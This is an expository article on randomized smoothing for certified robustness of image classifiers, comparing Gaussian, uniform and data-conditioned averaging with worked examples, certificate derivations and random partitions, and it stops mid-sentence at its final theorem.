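# Smoothing a classifier for certified robustness: averaging over a uniform distribution or over the data

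## What is averaged, and over which points

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier's answer at an input with its most common answer among many random points nearby. Researchers developed the method to defend against adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that are too small for a person to notice, but that an attacker has chosen so that the classifier gets the input wrong. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) describes an attacker who adds a few imperceptible dots to a stop sign, so that a self-driving car does not recognise it and drives on.

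Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks later broke many of the defences that were supported only by experiments. Smoothing is attractive because it supports proofs, but what one can prove depends on how one picks the nearby points. One option is to ignore where real inputs fall and either spread the points evenly over a region or scatter them with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. This needs only the classifier. The other option is to pick nearby points in proportion to how often real inputs occur there, which also needs data.

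### Risk and adversarial risk

Smoothing turns a base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. An input x is a list of d numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and so a point in d-dimensional space. Real inputs come from the data distribution D, which has probability density p. The support of D is the set of inputs that D can produce. For photographs, the support is a very small part of the space, since almost every random array of pixels looks like static.

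The definitions of error used here come from Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference AISTATS in 2020. They work with two classes, −1 and +1, and assume that every input x has one true class h(x). The risk of f is

R(f) = P[ f(X) ≠ h(X) ], with X drawn from D.

This is the probability that f errs on a fresh real input, or one minus its accuracy. The adversarial risk at distance ε is

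AR(f, ε) = P[ some η shorter than ε gives f(X + η) ≠ h(X) ].

Adversarial risk is the probability that an attacker can make f return the wrong class by moving a real input X by less than ε in Euclidean distance. Risk depends only on what f does on the support of the data distribution. Adversarial risk also depends on what f does just outside the support, because the perturbed input X + η may fall there.

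At ε = 0 the adversarial risk equals the risk, and it can only grow with ε. There is also an upper limit:

AR(f, ε) ≤ R(f) + P[ f is not constant on the ball of radius ε around X ].

(The paper's statement of this fact omits the "not"; its proofs include it.) The same inequality holds for g and separates two requirements. The smoothed classifier has to be right on most real inputs, and it has to return one class throughout the neighbourhood of most real inputs. A certificate, meaning a proof that g does not change within some distance of a given input, helps with the second requirement but does not show that the class is correct.

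### Three ways to take the vote

All versions of smoothing add up the same indicator over many points and differ only in the weight they give each point. The indicator 1[f(z) = c] equals 1 if f returns class c at the point z, and 0 otherwise. The smoothed classifier returns the class with the highest weighted sum.

| Vote | Score of class c at input x | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian averaging | ∫ 1[f(z) = c] · γ(x − z) dz | access to f |
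| Uniform averaging | ∫ 1[f(z) = c] · u(z) dz | access to f |
| Data-conditioned averaging | ∫ 1[f(z) = c] · γ(x − z) · p(z) dz | access to f and samples from D |

Here γ is the density of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and u is constant on a region A(x) containing x and zero elsewhere. The data-conditioned score can also use u in place of γ, which gives an unweighted majority vote over the real inputs in A(x).

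Cohen and colleagues use the Gaussian vote. Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a neural network, so they estimate it by adding noise to x many times, running f on each noisy copy, and counting the classes. This needs only black-box access, which means submitting inputs to f and reading its answers. From the counts they derive a certificate whose radius grows with σ and with the lead of the winning class. The theorem assumes nothing about f, but g is useful only if f still classifies well under Gaussian noise, which is a stronger requirement than accuracy on clean data. In practice people usually meet it by training f on noisy copies of the data, so they are no longer smoothing whatever accurate classifier they already had.

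Cao and Gong used an early form of the uniform vote. They had noticed that adversarial examples tend to lie close to the boundary between classes. When they drew 10,000 points from a small cube around each of several adversarial versions of a handwritten 0, f still labelled most of the points 0. They therefore classified each input by the label f gave most often to points drawn uniformly from the cube around it. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, this reduced the success rate of a leading family of attacks from 100% to less than 20%. On the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the rate fell below 7%. An attacker who knew about the defence and doubled the perturbation could raise the success rate on MNIST to 64%, and Cao and Gong offered no proof of robustness. They chose the largest cube that did not reduce accuracy on a validation set of ordinary labelled examples, so choosing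 the region required data, although evaluating the vote requires only f.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) defines g for any noise distribution that moves with the input, so one formula covers both the Gaussian vote and Cao and Gong's uniform vote over a cube. The formula does not cover Głuch and Urbanke's uniform vote, which divides the space into fixed cells and averages over the cell that contains x. Every x in a cell is averaged over the same points, so g gives the same answer throughout that cell.

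Data-conditioned averaging is the only one of the three that uses the data distribution p. (Głuch and Urbanke's printed formula has f(x) inside the indicator, a misprint for f(z).) Since p is rarely known, one estimates the score from a pool of real inputs. These inputs don't need labels, because the vote uses f's outputs.

### Is access to an accurate classifier enough?

In the Gaussian method, the certificate at x depends on how f's answers split under noise, and we can infer little about that split from high accuracy. Głuch and Urbanke therefore asked whether black-box access to an accurate f is enough to build a g that is guaranteed to be both accurate and robust. Either property alone is easy to achieve, since a classifier that always returns the same class is perfectly robust and f itself is already accurate.

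The body of the paper gives a more conditional answer than the abstract, which reads like an unqualified yes. Given f and unlabelled samples from D, the paper proves bounds on the adversarial risk of g without assuming anything about f beyond its risk. Given f alone, the same bounds hold only if f has a further property, roughly that its uniform average over a cell favours the same class as its average over the data in that cell. The paper's two-disc example shows why this condition can't simply be dropped.

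### Two discs

Real inputs fall uniformly on two discs of radius 1 in the plane, one centred at (−2, 0) and the other at (2, 0). The true class is −1 on the left disc and +1 on the right. The classifier f returns −1 on the left disc and +1 everywhere else, including the part of the plane with no real inputs.

This f makes no mistakes on real inputs, so R(f) = 0. But it is easy to attack, because a small perturbation can move an input near the rim of the left disc outside it. For ε = 0.1, the vulnerable band along the rim holds 19% of the left disc, so AR(f, 0.1) = 9.5%. A classifier that splits the plane along the vertical axis does much better, with zero adversarial risk for every ε up to 1.

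Now take the Gaussian vote at the centre of the left disc. Class −1 gets the share of the noise that stays within distance 1 of the centre. In two dimensions the length of Gaussian noise follows the Rayleigh distribution, so this share is

1 − exp(−1/(2σ²)).

That comes to 86% at σ = 0.5 and 39% at σ = 1. It drops below one half when exp(−1/(2σ²)) > 1/2, which means σ > 1/√(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.85. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) proves that the Gaussian vote for a ball is highest at its centre, so for σ above about 0.85, g returns +1 on the whole plane. It is then wrong on the entire left disc, which is half of the data, so smoothing has raised the classifier's risk from 0 to 1/2.

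Głuch and Urbanke state the threshold as roughly 1.48, which is sufficient but not exact. A one-dimensional Gaussian with this σ has half its mass within distance 1 of its mean, so 1.48 is the right threshold for a vertical strip of width 2. The disc covers only part of such a strip, and at σ = 1.48 it gets only about 20% of the vote at its own centre.

A smaller σ reduces the error but does not eliminate it. At a point on the rim, less than half of the noise lands inside the disc however small σ is, so g always errs on a band just inside the rim. At σ = 0.5, g returns −1 only within about 0.86 of the centre, and its risk is about 13%. Uniform averaging has the same problem. If the vote covers a square centred on x, class −1 cannot win anywhere once the side exceeds √(2π) ≈ 2.51, because the square then has more than twice the area of the disc.

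The data-conditioned vote makes no errors here, at any σ. The density p is zero off the discs and constant on them, so the vote is a contest between the two discs. Take any x to the left of the vertical axis. Every point of the left disc is closer to x than its mirror image in the right disc, and so it carries more weight. Class −1 wins at every such x, and by the same argument +1 wins on the other side. The result is exactly the classifier that splits the plane along the axis, so smoothing has also repaired f's weakness at the rim. The numbers at the centre of the left disc make the mechanism plain. With σ = 1, the Gaussian puts 39% of its mass on the left disc, 0.06% on the right disc, and the remaining 60% or so where no real input ever falls. Discard that remainder, and −1 has more than 99.8% of the vote. (Distance-weighted data averaging is not safe in general, though: Głuch and Urbanke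 also construct a task on which it multiplies the error of f enormously.)

The problem comes entirely from the values of f off the discs, which risk does not constrain. Consider a second classifier, f′, that returns −1 to the left of the vertical axis and +1 to the right. It agrees with f on every real input, so no accuracy test on real inputs could distinguish them. But f′ is linear, and Cohen and colleagues show that Gaussian smoothing leaves a linear two-class classifier unchanged, so smoothing f′ gives risk 0, while smoothing f gives risk 1/2. Anyone who averages without regard to the data therefore has to find out what f does at inputs that the data never contain.

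### Beyond the plane

In the plane, the example needs noise nearly as large as the radius of the disc. In high dimensions, a modest σ moves nearly all the points out of a ball, because Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a typical length of about σ√d. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that, with two classes, a ball of radius 1 disappears from the smoothed classifier at σ = 0.651 in 3 dimensions and at σ = 0.141 in 50. More generally, they prove that with c classes a ball-shaped region of radius R has vanished once σ exceeds R√(c/d).

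Real classifiers do not have ball-shaped regions, so these thresholds do not apply to them directly. The same paper reports a similar loss in image classifiers that were trained without noise and then smoothed with the Gaussian vote. On CIFAR-10, the median class had an accuracy of 91% before smoothing. At σ = 0.5, more than three quarters of the classes had an accuracy of zero, while the best-scoring class had 98%, much as the +1 class expands to fill the plane in the example.

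Training on noisy copies helps a good deal, which makes sense if the problem is f's behaviour away from the data, since such training changes that behaviour. But it does not close the gap in accuracy between classes. With noise of σ = 0.12 in both training and voting, the smoothed classifier got 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles right. With σ = 1.00, it got 22% of cats and 68% of ships right. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021), which discusses these figures, treats the gap as a serious fairness problem that must be solved before the method is fit for full practical use.

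## Deciding which guarantee is needed

A Gaussian smoothing certificate shows only that the smoothed classifier g is constant around a single input, so the theorem behind it applies equally whether g is accurate or gets most inputs wrong. An accuracy bound limits the share of real inputs on which g errs. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because both are proofs about g, but they need different information, so the choice of averaging method depends on which one the application needs.

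Głuch and Urbanke prove an accuracy bound for a data-conditioned vote in which all the points of a cell share one answer. If no cell is more than ε across, then

R(g) ≤ 2S(ε) + 2R(f).

The separation function S(ε) is the smallest share of the data whose removal leaves the two classes at least ε apart. When the classes are already that far apart, S(ε) is zero, and if f errs on 1% of real inputs, g errs on at most 2%.

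All three terms are probabilities under the data distribution D, and g takes its vote over points drawn from D. No similar inequality holds for a vote that ignores D. In the two-disc example, the right-hand side is zero for every ε up to 2, yet the Gaussian g can err on half of the data.

A certificate does not involve D or the true classes. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that the Gaussian bound depends only on the vote share, the noise level and the radius, not on the architecture of f or the particular input.

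### The Gaussian certificate

Suppose there are two classes, and f returns class A on a share v of the noisy copies of x, where v is more than one half. If an attacker moves x to x + δ, the noisy copies are drawn around x + δ instead. The smoothed classifier still returns A if f returns A on more than half of the new copies. Since we know only v about f, we have to allow for the f with that v whose share falls the most.

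Cohen and colleagues find this worst case with an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics about the best way to tell two distributions apart. To make the vote at x + δ as low as possible while keeping the vote at x equal to v, we let f return A where the noise around x is densest relative to the noise around x + δ. For two Gaussians of equal width, the ratio of the two densities depends only on a point's position along the direction of δ, and it decreases in that direction. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side where x lies.

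Let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ⁻¹(v) is the number of standard deviations below which a share v of the bell curve falls. For class A to get exactly the share v at x, the boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(v) from x. Moving the noise a distance ‖δ‖ towards the boundary reduces A's share to

Φ( Φ⁻¹(v) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

This is more than one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(v), so the certified radius is

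R = σΦ⁻¹(v).

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 0.9 for A, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. At a distance of 0.3 from x, the vote for A could fall as low as 75%. At 0.64 it could fall to 50%, so the guarantee ends there.

With more than two classes, if the top class has vote share v₁ and the runner-up has v₂, the radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(v₁) − Φ⁻¹(v₂)). Cohen and colleagues also prove that certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f than these vote shares. For any longer perturbation, some f with the same vote shares at x makes g's prediction change.

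In practice we can only estimate v, so we use a lower confidence limit in its place, and the certificate holds with high probability. In *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) point out that this limits the radius. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, and we accept a 0.1% chance of error, the lower limit for v is 0.99993. The radius then cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however robust g is at that input.

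### The certificate for uniform noise on a cube

For uniform noise, the answer to the same question depends on how much two cubes overlap. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) adds an independent, uniformly random number between −λ and λ to each coordinate of x, so the vote covers a cube centred at x with sides of length 2λ.

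When the attacker moves x, the cube moves with it, leaving some of its old volume and taking in an equal amount of new volume. In the worst case, f returns A everywhere in the volume the cube leaves and the other class everywhere in the volume it enters. If the cube leaves a share s of its volume, the vote for A then falls from v to v − s. The answer stays A as long as s is less than v − 1/2.

A move of δᵢ in coordinate i leaves a fraction 1 − |δᵢ|/(2λ) of the cube's extent overlapping in that coordinate, and the overlapping share of the volume is the product of these fractions. How large s can get depends on how we limit the attacker. Suppose the limit is on the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes to all coordinates. Then the attacker does the most damage by spending the whole budget r on one coordinate, which gives s = r/(2λ). Setting this equal to v − 1/2 gives the radius

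R₁ = 2λ(v − 1/2).

With λ = 1 and v = 0.9, the cube can lose 40% of its volume before the prediction can change. The cube is 2 wide, so the ℓ1 radius is 0.8.

The result is much weaker if the limit is on the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any one coordinate. The attacker can then shift all d coordinates by r, which shrinks the overlap to (1 − r/(2λ))^d. The table compares the two kinds of noise at a vote of 0.9, with d = 784 in the ℓ∞ rows, the number of pixels in an MNIST image. The noise levels are similar, since uniform noise with λ = 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.58 per coordinate.

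| Noise | Limit on the attacker | Certified radius | Value at v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | Euclidean | σΦ⁻¹(v) | 0.64 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ℓ1 | σΦ⁻¹(v) | 0.64 |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ℓ∞ | σΦ⁻¹(v)/√d | 0.023 |
| Uniform, λ = 1 | ℓ1 | 2λ(v − 1/2) | 0.80 |
| Uniform, λ = 1 | ℓ∞ | 2λ(1 − (3/2 − v)^(1/d)) | 0.0013 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one step on the usual scale of 256 grey levels is about 0.004, so the guarantee in the last row does not cover changing every pixel by one step. The uniform vote also does badly against an attacker with a Euclidean limit, the kind used in the definition of adversarial risk. Because the attacker can spread a small change evenly over all 784 pixels, the uniform vote's guaranteed Euclidean radius is below 0.04, compared with 0.64 for the Gaussian.

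Lee and colleagues themselves consider the uniform certificate inadequate, because its ℓ1 radius can never exceed λ, even when f is unanimous. It is still a good choice against modest ℓ1 attacks. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* shows that, among regions of a given volume, the Wulff crystal loses the least overlap under the attacker's worst small shift. The crystal's shape depends on how we limit the attacker, and for an ℓ1 limit it is a cube.

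These formulas don't apply to a uniform vote over fixed cells, where the certificate is simply the distance to the nearest cell wall.

### A valid certificate for a wrong answer

In the two-disc example with σ = 1.48, noise added at the centre of the left disc stays inside the disc about 20% of the time, so f returns +1 on the remaining 80%. The Gaussian formula gives a radius of 1.48 × Φ⁻¹(0.796), or about 1.22. Since the disc has a radius of 1, this certificate covers all of it. It correctly proves that g returns +1 throughout the left disc, where the true class is −1, and so that g is wrong on half of the data.

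Raising the noise to σ = 3 gives class +1 95% of the vote at the same point and increases the radius to 4.8. Anyone tuning σ for the largest certificates would therefore choose the larger value, although g is just as wrong with it.

By contrast, the base classifier f′ splits the plane along the vertical axis. Cohen and colleagues show that the Gaussian radius for a linear classifier equals the true distance to the boundary. At the centre of the left disc, that distance is 2 and the certified class is −1, which is correct. The certificates for f and f′ are both valid, and the vote counts do not show which one is for the correct class. Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, noting that the radius formula holds whatever class g predicts.

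Researchers usually deal with this by reporting certified accuracy, the share of labelled test inputs that g classifies correctly with a certified radius above some chosen value. This requires labelled inputs drawn from D, but not the density of D. It is also measured on a finished g, rather than being a limit derived beforehand from the accuracy of f.

For many users, a certificate and such a measurement are enough. If you can train f on noisy inputs and have a good labelled test set, you can use Gaussian averaging and check how often the certified answer is right. The accuracy bound is more valuable when someone else has established the accuracy of f and you have no labelled data to test g on, because you can't tell from a certificate whether smoothing has made the classifier inaccurate.

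### When the noise changes with the input

The Gaussian formula does not give a valid certificate when the vote is taken over real data to improve accuracy. Both derivations above assume that the votes at x and x + δ use the same noise distribution, shifted by δ. In distance-weighted data averaging, a point z has weight γ(x − z) · p(z). The Gaussian factor γ moves with x but the data density p does not, so the distribution we average over changes shape as x moves.

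The two discs show how large the error can be. If σ = 0.5 and the input is (−0.5, 0), halfway between the left disc and the vertical axis, every point of the left disc has at least e⁴, or about 55, times the weight of its mirror image in the right disc. Class −1 therefore gets at least 98.2% of the data-weighted vote. The Gaussian formula would convert that share into a radius of at least 1.05, but g's prediction changes at the axis, only 0.5 away.

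We can redo the worst-case argument for this vote. The density p appears in the weights at both x and x + δ and cancels in their ratio, so the worst f still has a flat boundary. But the share of the vote on each side of the boundary now depends on how the data lie around x, so Φ no longer describes it, and we cannot calculate the radius without D. Such a certificate would lose the main advantage that certificates have over accuracy bounds.

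Most research on this problem concerns a simpler case, in which the noise stays Gaussian but σ depends on the input. Some authors call this "data-dependent" smoothing, although the vote still doesn't depend on where real data fall. Researchers vary σ because an input far from any class boundary can tolerate a lot of noise, and so get a large radius, while an input near a boundary needs a small σ to be classified correctly at all. For each input, Alfarra and colleagues search for the σ that gives the largest radius.

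If an attacker submits x + δ, the method chooses a new σ for that input, and the new vote may have a different winner. The certificate at x covers only votes that use the σ chosen for x.

### Repairing the certificate with a memory

Alfarra and colleagues deal with this by storing every classified input with its answer and certified ball. If a new input falls inside a stored ball but gets a different answer, the system replaces the new answer with the stored one and shrinks the new ball to fit inside the stored ball. If the new input falls outside the stored ball but the two balls overlap and have different answers, the system keeps the new answer and shrinks the new ball until they no longer overlap. As a result, overlapping balls always have the same answer.

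For models trained by Cohen and colleagues' method, varying σ raised certified accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 0.5 from 40.1% to 47.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0% to 53.6% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. With uniform noise, varying λ instead raised certified accuracy at an ℓ1 distance of 0.5 from 75% to 82% on CIFAR-10 and from 67% to 70% on ImageNet.

Alfarra and colleagues found no overlapping balls with different answers in these experiments, so the memory never had to change anything. This is limited evidence of safety under attack, because the experiments certified ordinary test images, whereas an attacker would deliberately submit an input close to another one. The repair also makes g depend on the order in which inputs arrive. If the attacker's version of an image comes first and gets a wrong answer, the system stores that answer and may then give it to the genuine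 image too. This satisfies the certificate's requirement that the answers agree, even though both are wrong.

### How much can σ vary?

Another approach is to let σ vary freely and account for the variation in the proof. Súkeník and colleagues showed that when the vote uses σ₀ at x and σ₁ at the attacked point, the boundary of the worst-case f is a sphere instead of a flat plane, with one class inside and the other outside. This is a serious problem in high dimensions, where nearly all the noise lies in a thin shell around its typical length of σ√d, so even a slight change in σ moves it to a nearly separate shell. An f could return one class on the old shell and the other class on the new one. We can then infer almost nothing about the vote with σ₁ from the vote with σ₀, even if the attacker hasn't moved the input.

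Súkeník and colleagues calculate how far σ can fall before certification becomes impossible at any distance. When σ₁ is smaller than σ₀, a simplified version of their result rules out a certificate whenever

σ₁/σ₀ < √( 1 − 2√( −ln(1 − v)/d ) ).

The permitted variation therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√d. Their more exact calculation gives the following minimum ratios.

| Dataset | Vote of 0.9 | Vote of 0.999 |
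|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.946 | 0.908 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.953 |
| ImageNet | 0.997 | 0.994 |

On ImageNet, with a vote of 0.9, a drop in σ of just over 0.3% rules out any certificate. These ratios only mark where certification becomes impossible, so certifying a useful distance requires σ₁ to be even closer to σ₀. A higher vote helps a little, but not nearly enough to let σ adapt to individual images.

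The same paper builds a valid method within these limits. The method sets σ based on an input's distance from its 20 nearest training examples, and lets σ change by only about 1% or 2% per unit of distance. It did better than a constant σ at low noise levels (0.12 and 0.25) on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, but generally worse at 0.50. It also did not significantly reduce the differences in accuracy between classes, which were one of the reasons for trying it. The calculations were too numerically unstable for ImageNet.

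### Fixing the noise for the clean input

In *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*, Hong, Kundu and colleagues (2025) present UCAN, a method that gives each pixel its own noise level. In its most flexible version, a small neural network chooses these levels separately for each image. They point out that if the noise depends on the input, the certified input and the attacked input may get different noise, and the usual proof no longer applies. They therefore choose the noise from the clean input x and keep it for every perturbed version of x.

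With the noise held fixed, the usual proof does go through. But a deployed system receives only x + δ, so it cannot recover the noise that the certificate assumes. UCAN's prediction procedure generates the noise from the input it receives, which under attack is x + δ. The theorem is therefore about a classifier that the defender could not run under attack. Hong and colleagues report improvements of up to 182.6% in certified accuracy at large radii, but any part of this that comes from the image-specific version is not evidence that a deployed system is protected. UCAN's two simpler versions avoid the problem because they apply one noise pattern to all images.

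### Holding the noise constant within a region

The noise can be adapted without a memory or access to the clean input. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the ordinary Gaussian certificate remains valid if σ is constant throughout the certified ball, even if it varies elsewhere. If every point within a distance R_σ of x gets the same σ as x, an attacker who stays within that distance faces ordinary Gaussian smoothing with a fixed σ. The final radius is the smaller of R_σ and the usual Gaussian radius. The limits that Súkeník and colleagues found don't apply, because they concern points that use different values of σ.

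We still need to show that σ is constant around x. Sun and colleagues treat the choice of σ as a separate classification problem. One smoothed classifier picks σ from a short list and certifies that choice, and another uses the chosen σ to classify the image. Each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the overall chance of failure is at most the sum of the two. Inference takes about 60% more computation than standard smoothing, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 15.6% higher in relative terms than with earlier input-dependent methods at a radius of 0.5, and 20.0% higher at 0.75.

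Głuch and Urbanke's cells limit an attacker's ability to exploit changes in the data-conditioned vote, as Sun and colleagues' method does for changes in σ. The data distribution may differ greatly between neighboring cells, but an attacker can exploit the difference only by pushing the input across a cell boundary.

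## Choosing the region to average over

In the two-disc example, the distance-weighted vote over real data made no errors, even though the space wasn't divided into cells. The reason for using cells is that the same vote can fail badly on other data, even when we know the data distribution exactly.

### When a dense cluster outvotes its neighbours

An example in the plane shows how the failure happens. Five tight clusters of real inputs lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, each at distance 1 from the center, and a sixth lies at the center. The central cluster holds 20% of the data and each outer cluster holds 16%. The true class is −1 everywhere. The base classifier f is correct on the outer clusters but returns +1 on the central one, so its risk is 20%.

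Now let g take a majority vote over all real inputs within distance 1.1 of x. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon are about 1.18 apart, so the vote at an outer cluster includes only that cluster and the central one, which outnumbers it by 20 to 16. The smoothed classifier therefore returns +1 on all five outer clusters. It corrects the central cluster, where the vote includes all the outer clusters, but its risk is now 80%.

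In the plane, at most five clusters can surround a sixth in this way. In d dimensions, both the number of surrounding clusters and the damage can grow exponentially with d. Głuch and Urbanke use this fact to build a data distribution on which the Gaussian-weighted data vote fails. They place the outer clusters on a sphere of radius ρ, at least 1.2ρ apart, and make the central cluster much heavier than any single outer one. As in the pentagon, f makes errors only on the central cluster.

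The Gaussian factor in the vote shrinks the weight of a real input at distance r by exp(−r²/(2σ²)). Głuch and Urbanke set ρ² = dσ²/10, so at an input in an outer cluster the central cluster's weight shrinks by a factor of e^(−0.05d). The other outer clusters are at least 1.2 times as far away, so their weight shrinks by at least e^(−0.072d). Count the vote of the input's own cluster as 1. There are e^(0.118d) outer clusters, and the central one is e^(0.108d) times as heavy as each of them, which gives

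- central cluster: e^(0.108d) · e^(−0.05d) = e^(0.058d)
- all other outer clusters together: at most e^(0.118d) · e^(−0.072d) = e^(0.046d).

In high dimensions the larger exponent wins easily, so g copies f's error onto every outer cluster. The central cluster holds only about e^(−0.01d) of the data, so f has a tiny risk while g is wrong on almost everything. (If half of the outer clusters belonged to class +1, g would be wrong on about half of the data.)

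The printed numbers need correcting because that many clusters do not fit on the sphere. The Kabatiansky–Levenshtein bound from coding theory limits the number of points at least 1.2ρ apart to about e^(0.102d) when d is large. The argument still holds with smaller numbers.

| | As printed | With numbers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of outer clusters | e^(0.118d) | e^(0.04d) |
| Weight of the centre relative to one outer cluster | e^(0.108d) | e^(0.035d) |
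| Squared radius of the sphere | dσ²/10 | dσ²/20 |
| Centre's vote at an outer cluster | e^(0.058d) | e^(0.010d) |
| Vote of the other outer clusters, at most | e^(0.046d) | e^(0.004d) |
| Risk of f | e^(−0.01d) | e^(−0.005d) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so d = 3072. With the numbers in the last column, f would misclassify about one real input in five million, and g would misclassify nearly all of them.

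Knowing the data distribution does not help here, since the vote already uses it correctly. g fails because the neighbourhoods of different inputs overlap, so one misclassified cluster can decide the vote in exponentially many of them. A smaller σ would fix g on this data set, but the same construction with a smaller sphere would make g fail at that σ too.

### One vote per cell

Głuch and Urbanke remove the overlap by taking one vote in each fixed cell, so each real input counts in exactly one vote. In each cell, g returns the class that f returns most often on the real inputs there. In practice, one estimates this class from a sample. If all the data in a cell belong to one class, g can be wrong there only if f is wrong on at least half of that cell's data.

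In the pentagon example, suppose one cell contains the central cluster and one outer cluster, and each other cluster has its own cell. The central cluster outweighs the outer one in the shared cell, with 20% of the data against 16%, so g errs on both, or 36% of the data. That is worse than f's 20% error, but the error cannot spread to the other four clusters.

The general statement is the accuracy bound given earlier,

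R(g) ≤ 2S(ε) + 2R(f),

which holds for any partition in which two points of the same cell are always less than ε apart. The proof is short. Remove the smallest set of data that leaves the two classes at least ε apart. By definition, this set has share S(ε). Whatever data remain in a cell must all belong to one class, because two remaining inputs from different classes would be too far apart to share a cell.

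Suppose a single cell holds a share m of all the data. Let a be the share of all the data that lies in this cell and that we removed, and let b be the share that lies in this cell and that f gets wrong. There are two possibilities.

- g returns the class of the remaining data. Then g can err only on removed inputs, so its errors in this cell are at most a.
- g returns the other class. Then f returned that class on at least half of the cell's data. Each of those inputs is either one we removed or one that f got wrong, so m/2 ≤ a + b. Even if g errs on the entire cell, its errors are at most m ≤ 2a + 2b.

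Either way, g's errors in the cell are at most 2a + 2b. Over all cells, the a's add up to S(ε) and the b's add up to R(f), which gives the bound.

The factor of 2 on R(f) comes from majority voting, and no better proof can remove it. If f errs on just over half of the data in some cells and nowhere else, g errs on all the data in those cells, which is nearly twice as much as f gets wrong. An adversary who could choose where f errs would arrange the errors this way. When errors are scattered randomly, they rarely make up half of the data in a cell, so g is often more accurate than f.

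The proof doesn't depend on the shape of the cells or how we measure distance, so the bound also holds if we measure both the cells and the class gap by, say, the largest change to any one pixel.

### How far inputs lie from the walls

The accuracy bound gives no protection by itself. Cells could be so thin that every input lies right beside a wall, and a tiny push would then move it into a cell with a different answer. An input is safe from perturbations shorter than t if the whole ball of radius t around it lies inside its cell. Computer scientists who study random partitions call such an input padded. (Since ε now stands for the diameter of the cells, t stands for the attack distance in the rest of this section.)

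With a fixed partition, the data might lie along the walls. For example, many pixels in an MNIST image are exactly black, so a grid with a wall at that value would leave almost every image unpadded. Choosing the partition at random prevents this. If every point in the space has at most a 10% chance of being within t of a wall, then on average at most 10% of the data are within t of a wall, for any data distribution. The defender draws the partition once and keeps it. It doesn't need to be secret, because even an attacker who knows where the walls are cannot push a padded input across one.

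**Shifted cubes.** The simplest random partition is a grid of equal cubes that we shift by a random amount in every coordinate. A cube with side s has diameter s√d, so cells of diameter ε have side s = ε/√d. In any one coordinate, the chance of landing within t of a wall is 2t/s. There are d coordinates, and being near a wall in any of them is enough to spoil the padding, so the total chance is at most

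2dt/s = 2d^(3/2) · t/ε.

To keep this at 10% with d = 3072, we need t/ε = 0.1/(2 × 3072^(3/2)), so the guaranteed radius is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ times the cell's diameter.

This number is so small because, when d = 3072, a cube's side is 1/55 of its diameter and there are 3072 pairs of faces to avoid.

**Ball carving.** Rounder cells do better, and ball carving produces them from a set of centres. The centres are at least ε/4 apart, and every point is within ε/4 of one of them. The method draws one radius at random between ε/4 and ε/2 and puts the centres in random order. Each centre's cell contains all the points within that radius of it that are not in an earlier centre's cell. Each cell fits inside a ball of radius at most ε/2, so it is at most ε across.

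To see how often this cuts the ball of radius t around an input x, rank the centres by their distance from x. The centre in j-th place can cut the ball only if the random radius falls within t of its own distance from x. That is a window of length 2t in a range of length ε/4, so it has probability at most 8t/ε. The centre must also come before the j − 1 closer centres in the random order, because any of those would reach the ball too and claim some or all of it first. This has probability 1/j. If N centres are close enough to matter, the total chance of a cut is at most

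(8t/ε) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≤ (8t/ε) · (1 + ln N).

N grows exponentially with the dimension d, so ln N grows in proportion to d. The chance of a cut is therefore of order d · t/ε, compared with d^(3/2) · t/ε for cubes.

At d = 3072 this improvement is smaller than it seems, because ball carving has a larger constant. Głuch and Urbanke give 4t/ε, but the calculation above gives 8t/ε. At a 10% chance of a cut, their bound yields a radius of about 1.4 millionths of the diameter. The corrected bound yields about 0.7 millionths, which is a little more than twice the radius for cubes.

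In high dimensions, almost all of a cell's volume is close to its wall, whichever partition we choose. If we remove every point within t of the surface of a ball with diameter ε in d dimensions, a share (1 − 2t/ε)^d of its volume remains, and no other shape of the same diameter keeps a larger share.

| Partition | Chance that a point lies within t of a wall | Radius t at 10%, d = 3072 |
|---|---|---|
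| Shifted cubes | at most 2d^(3/2) · t/ε | 0.3 millionths of ε |
| Ball carving | at most (8t/ε)(1 + ln N) | 0.7 millionths of ε |
| Limit for any partition | at least 1 − (1 − 2t/ε)^d | 17 millionths of ε |

The last row applies to any partition that treats all points of the space alike. A partition can avoid it only if the data occupy a small part of the space and the partition takes advantage of this.

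### The resulting theorems

An attacker succeeds against g only if g was already wrong on the clean input or if the input is not padded. Adding the two shares gives the form of Głuch and Urbanke's theorems. On average over the random partition,

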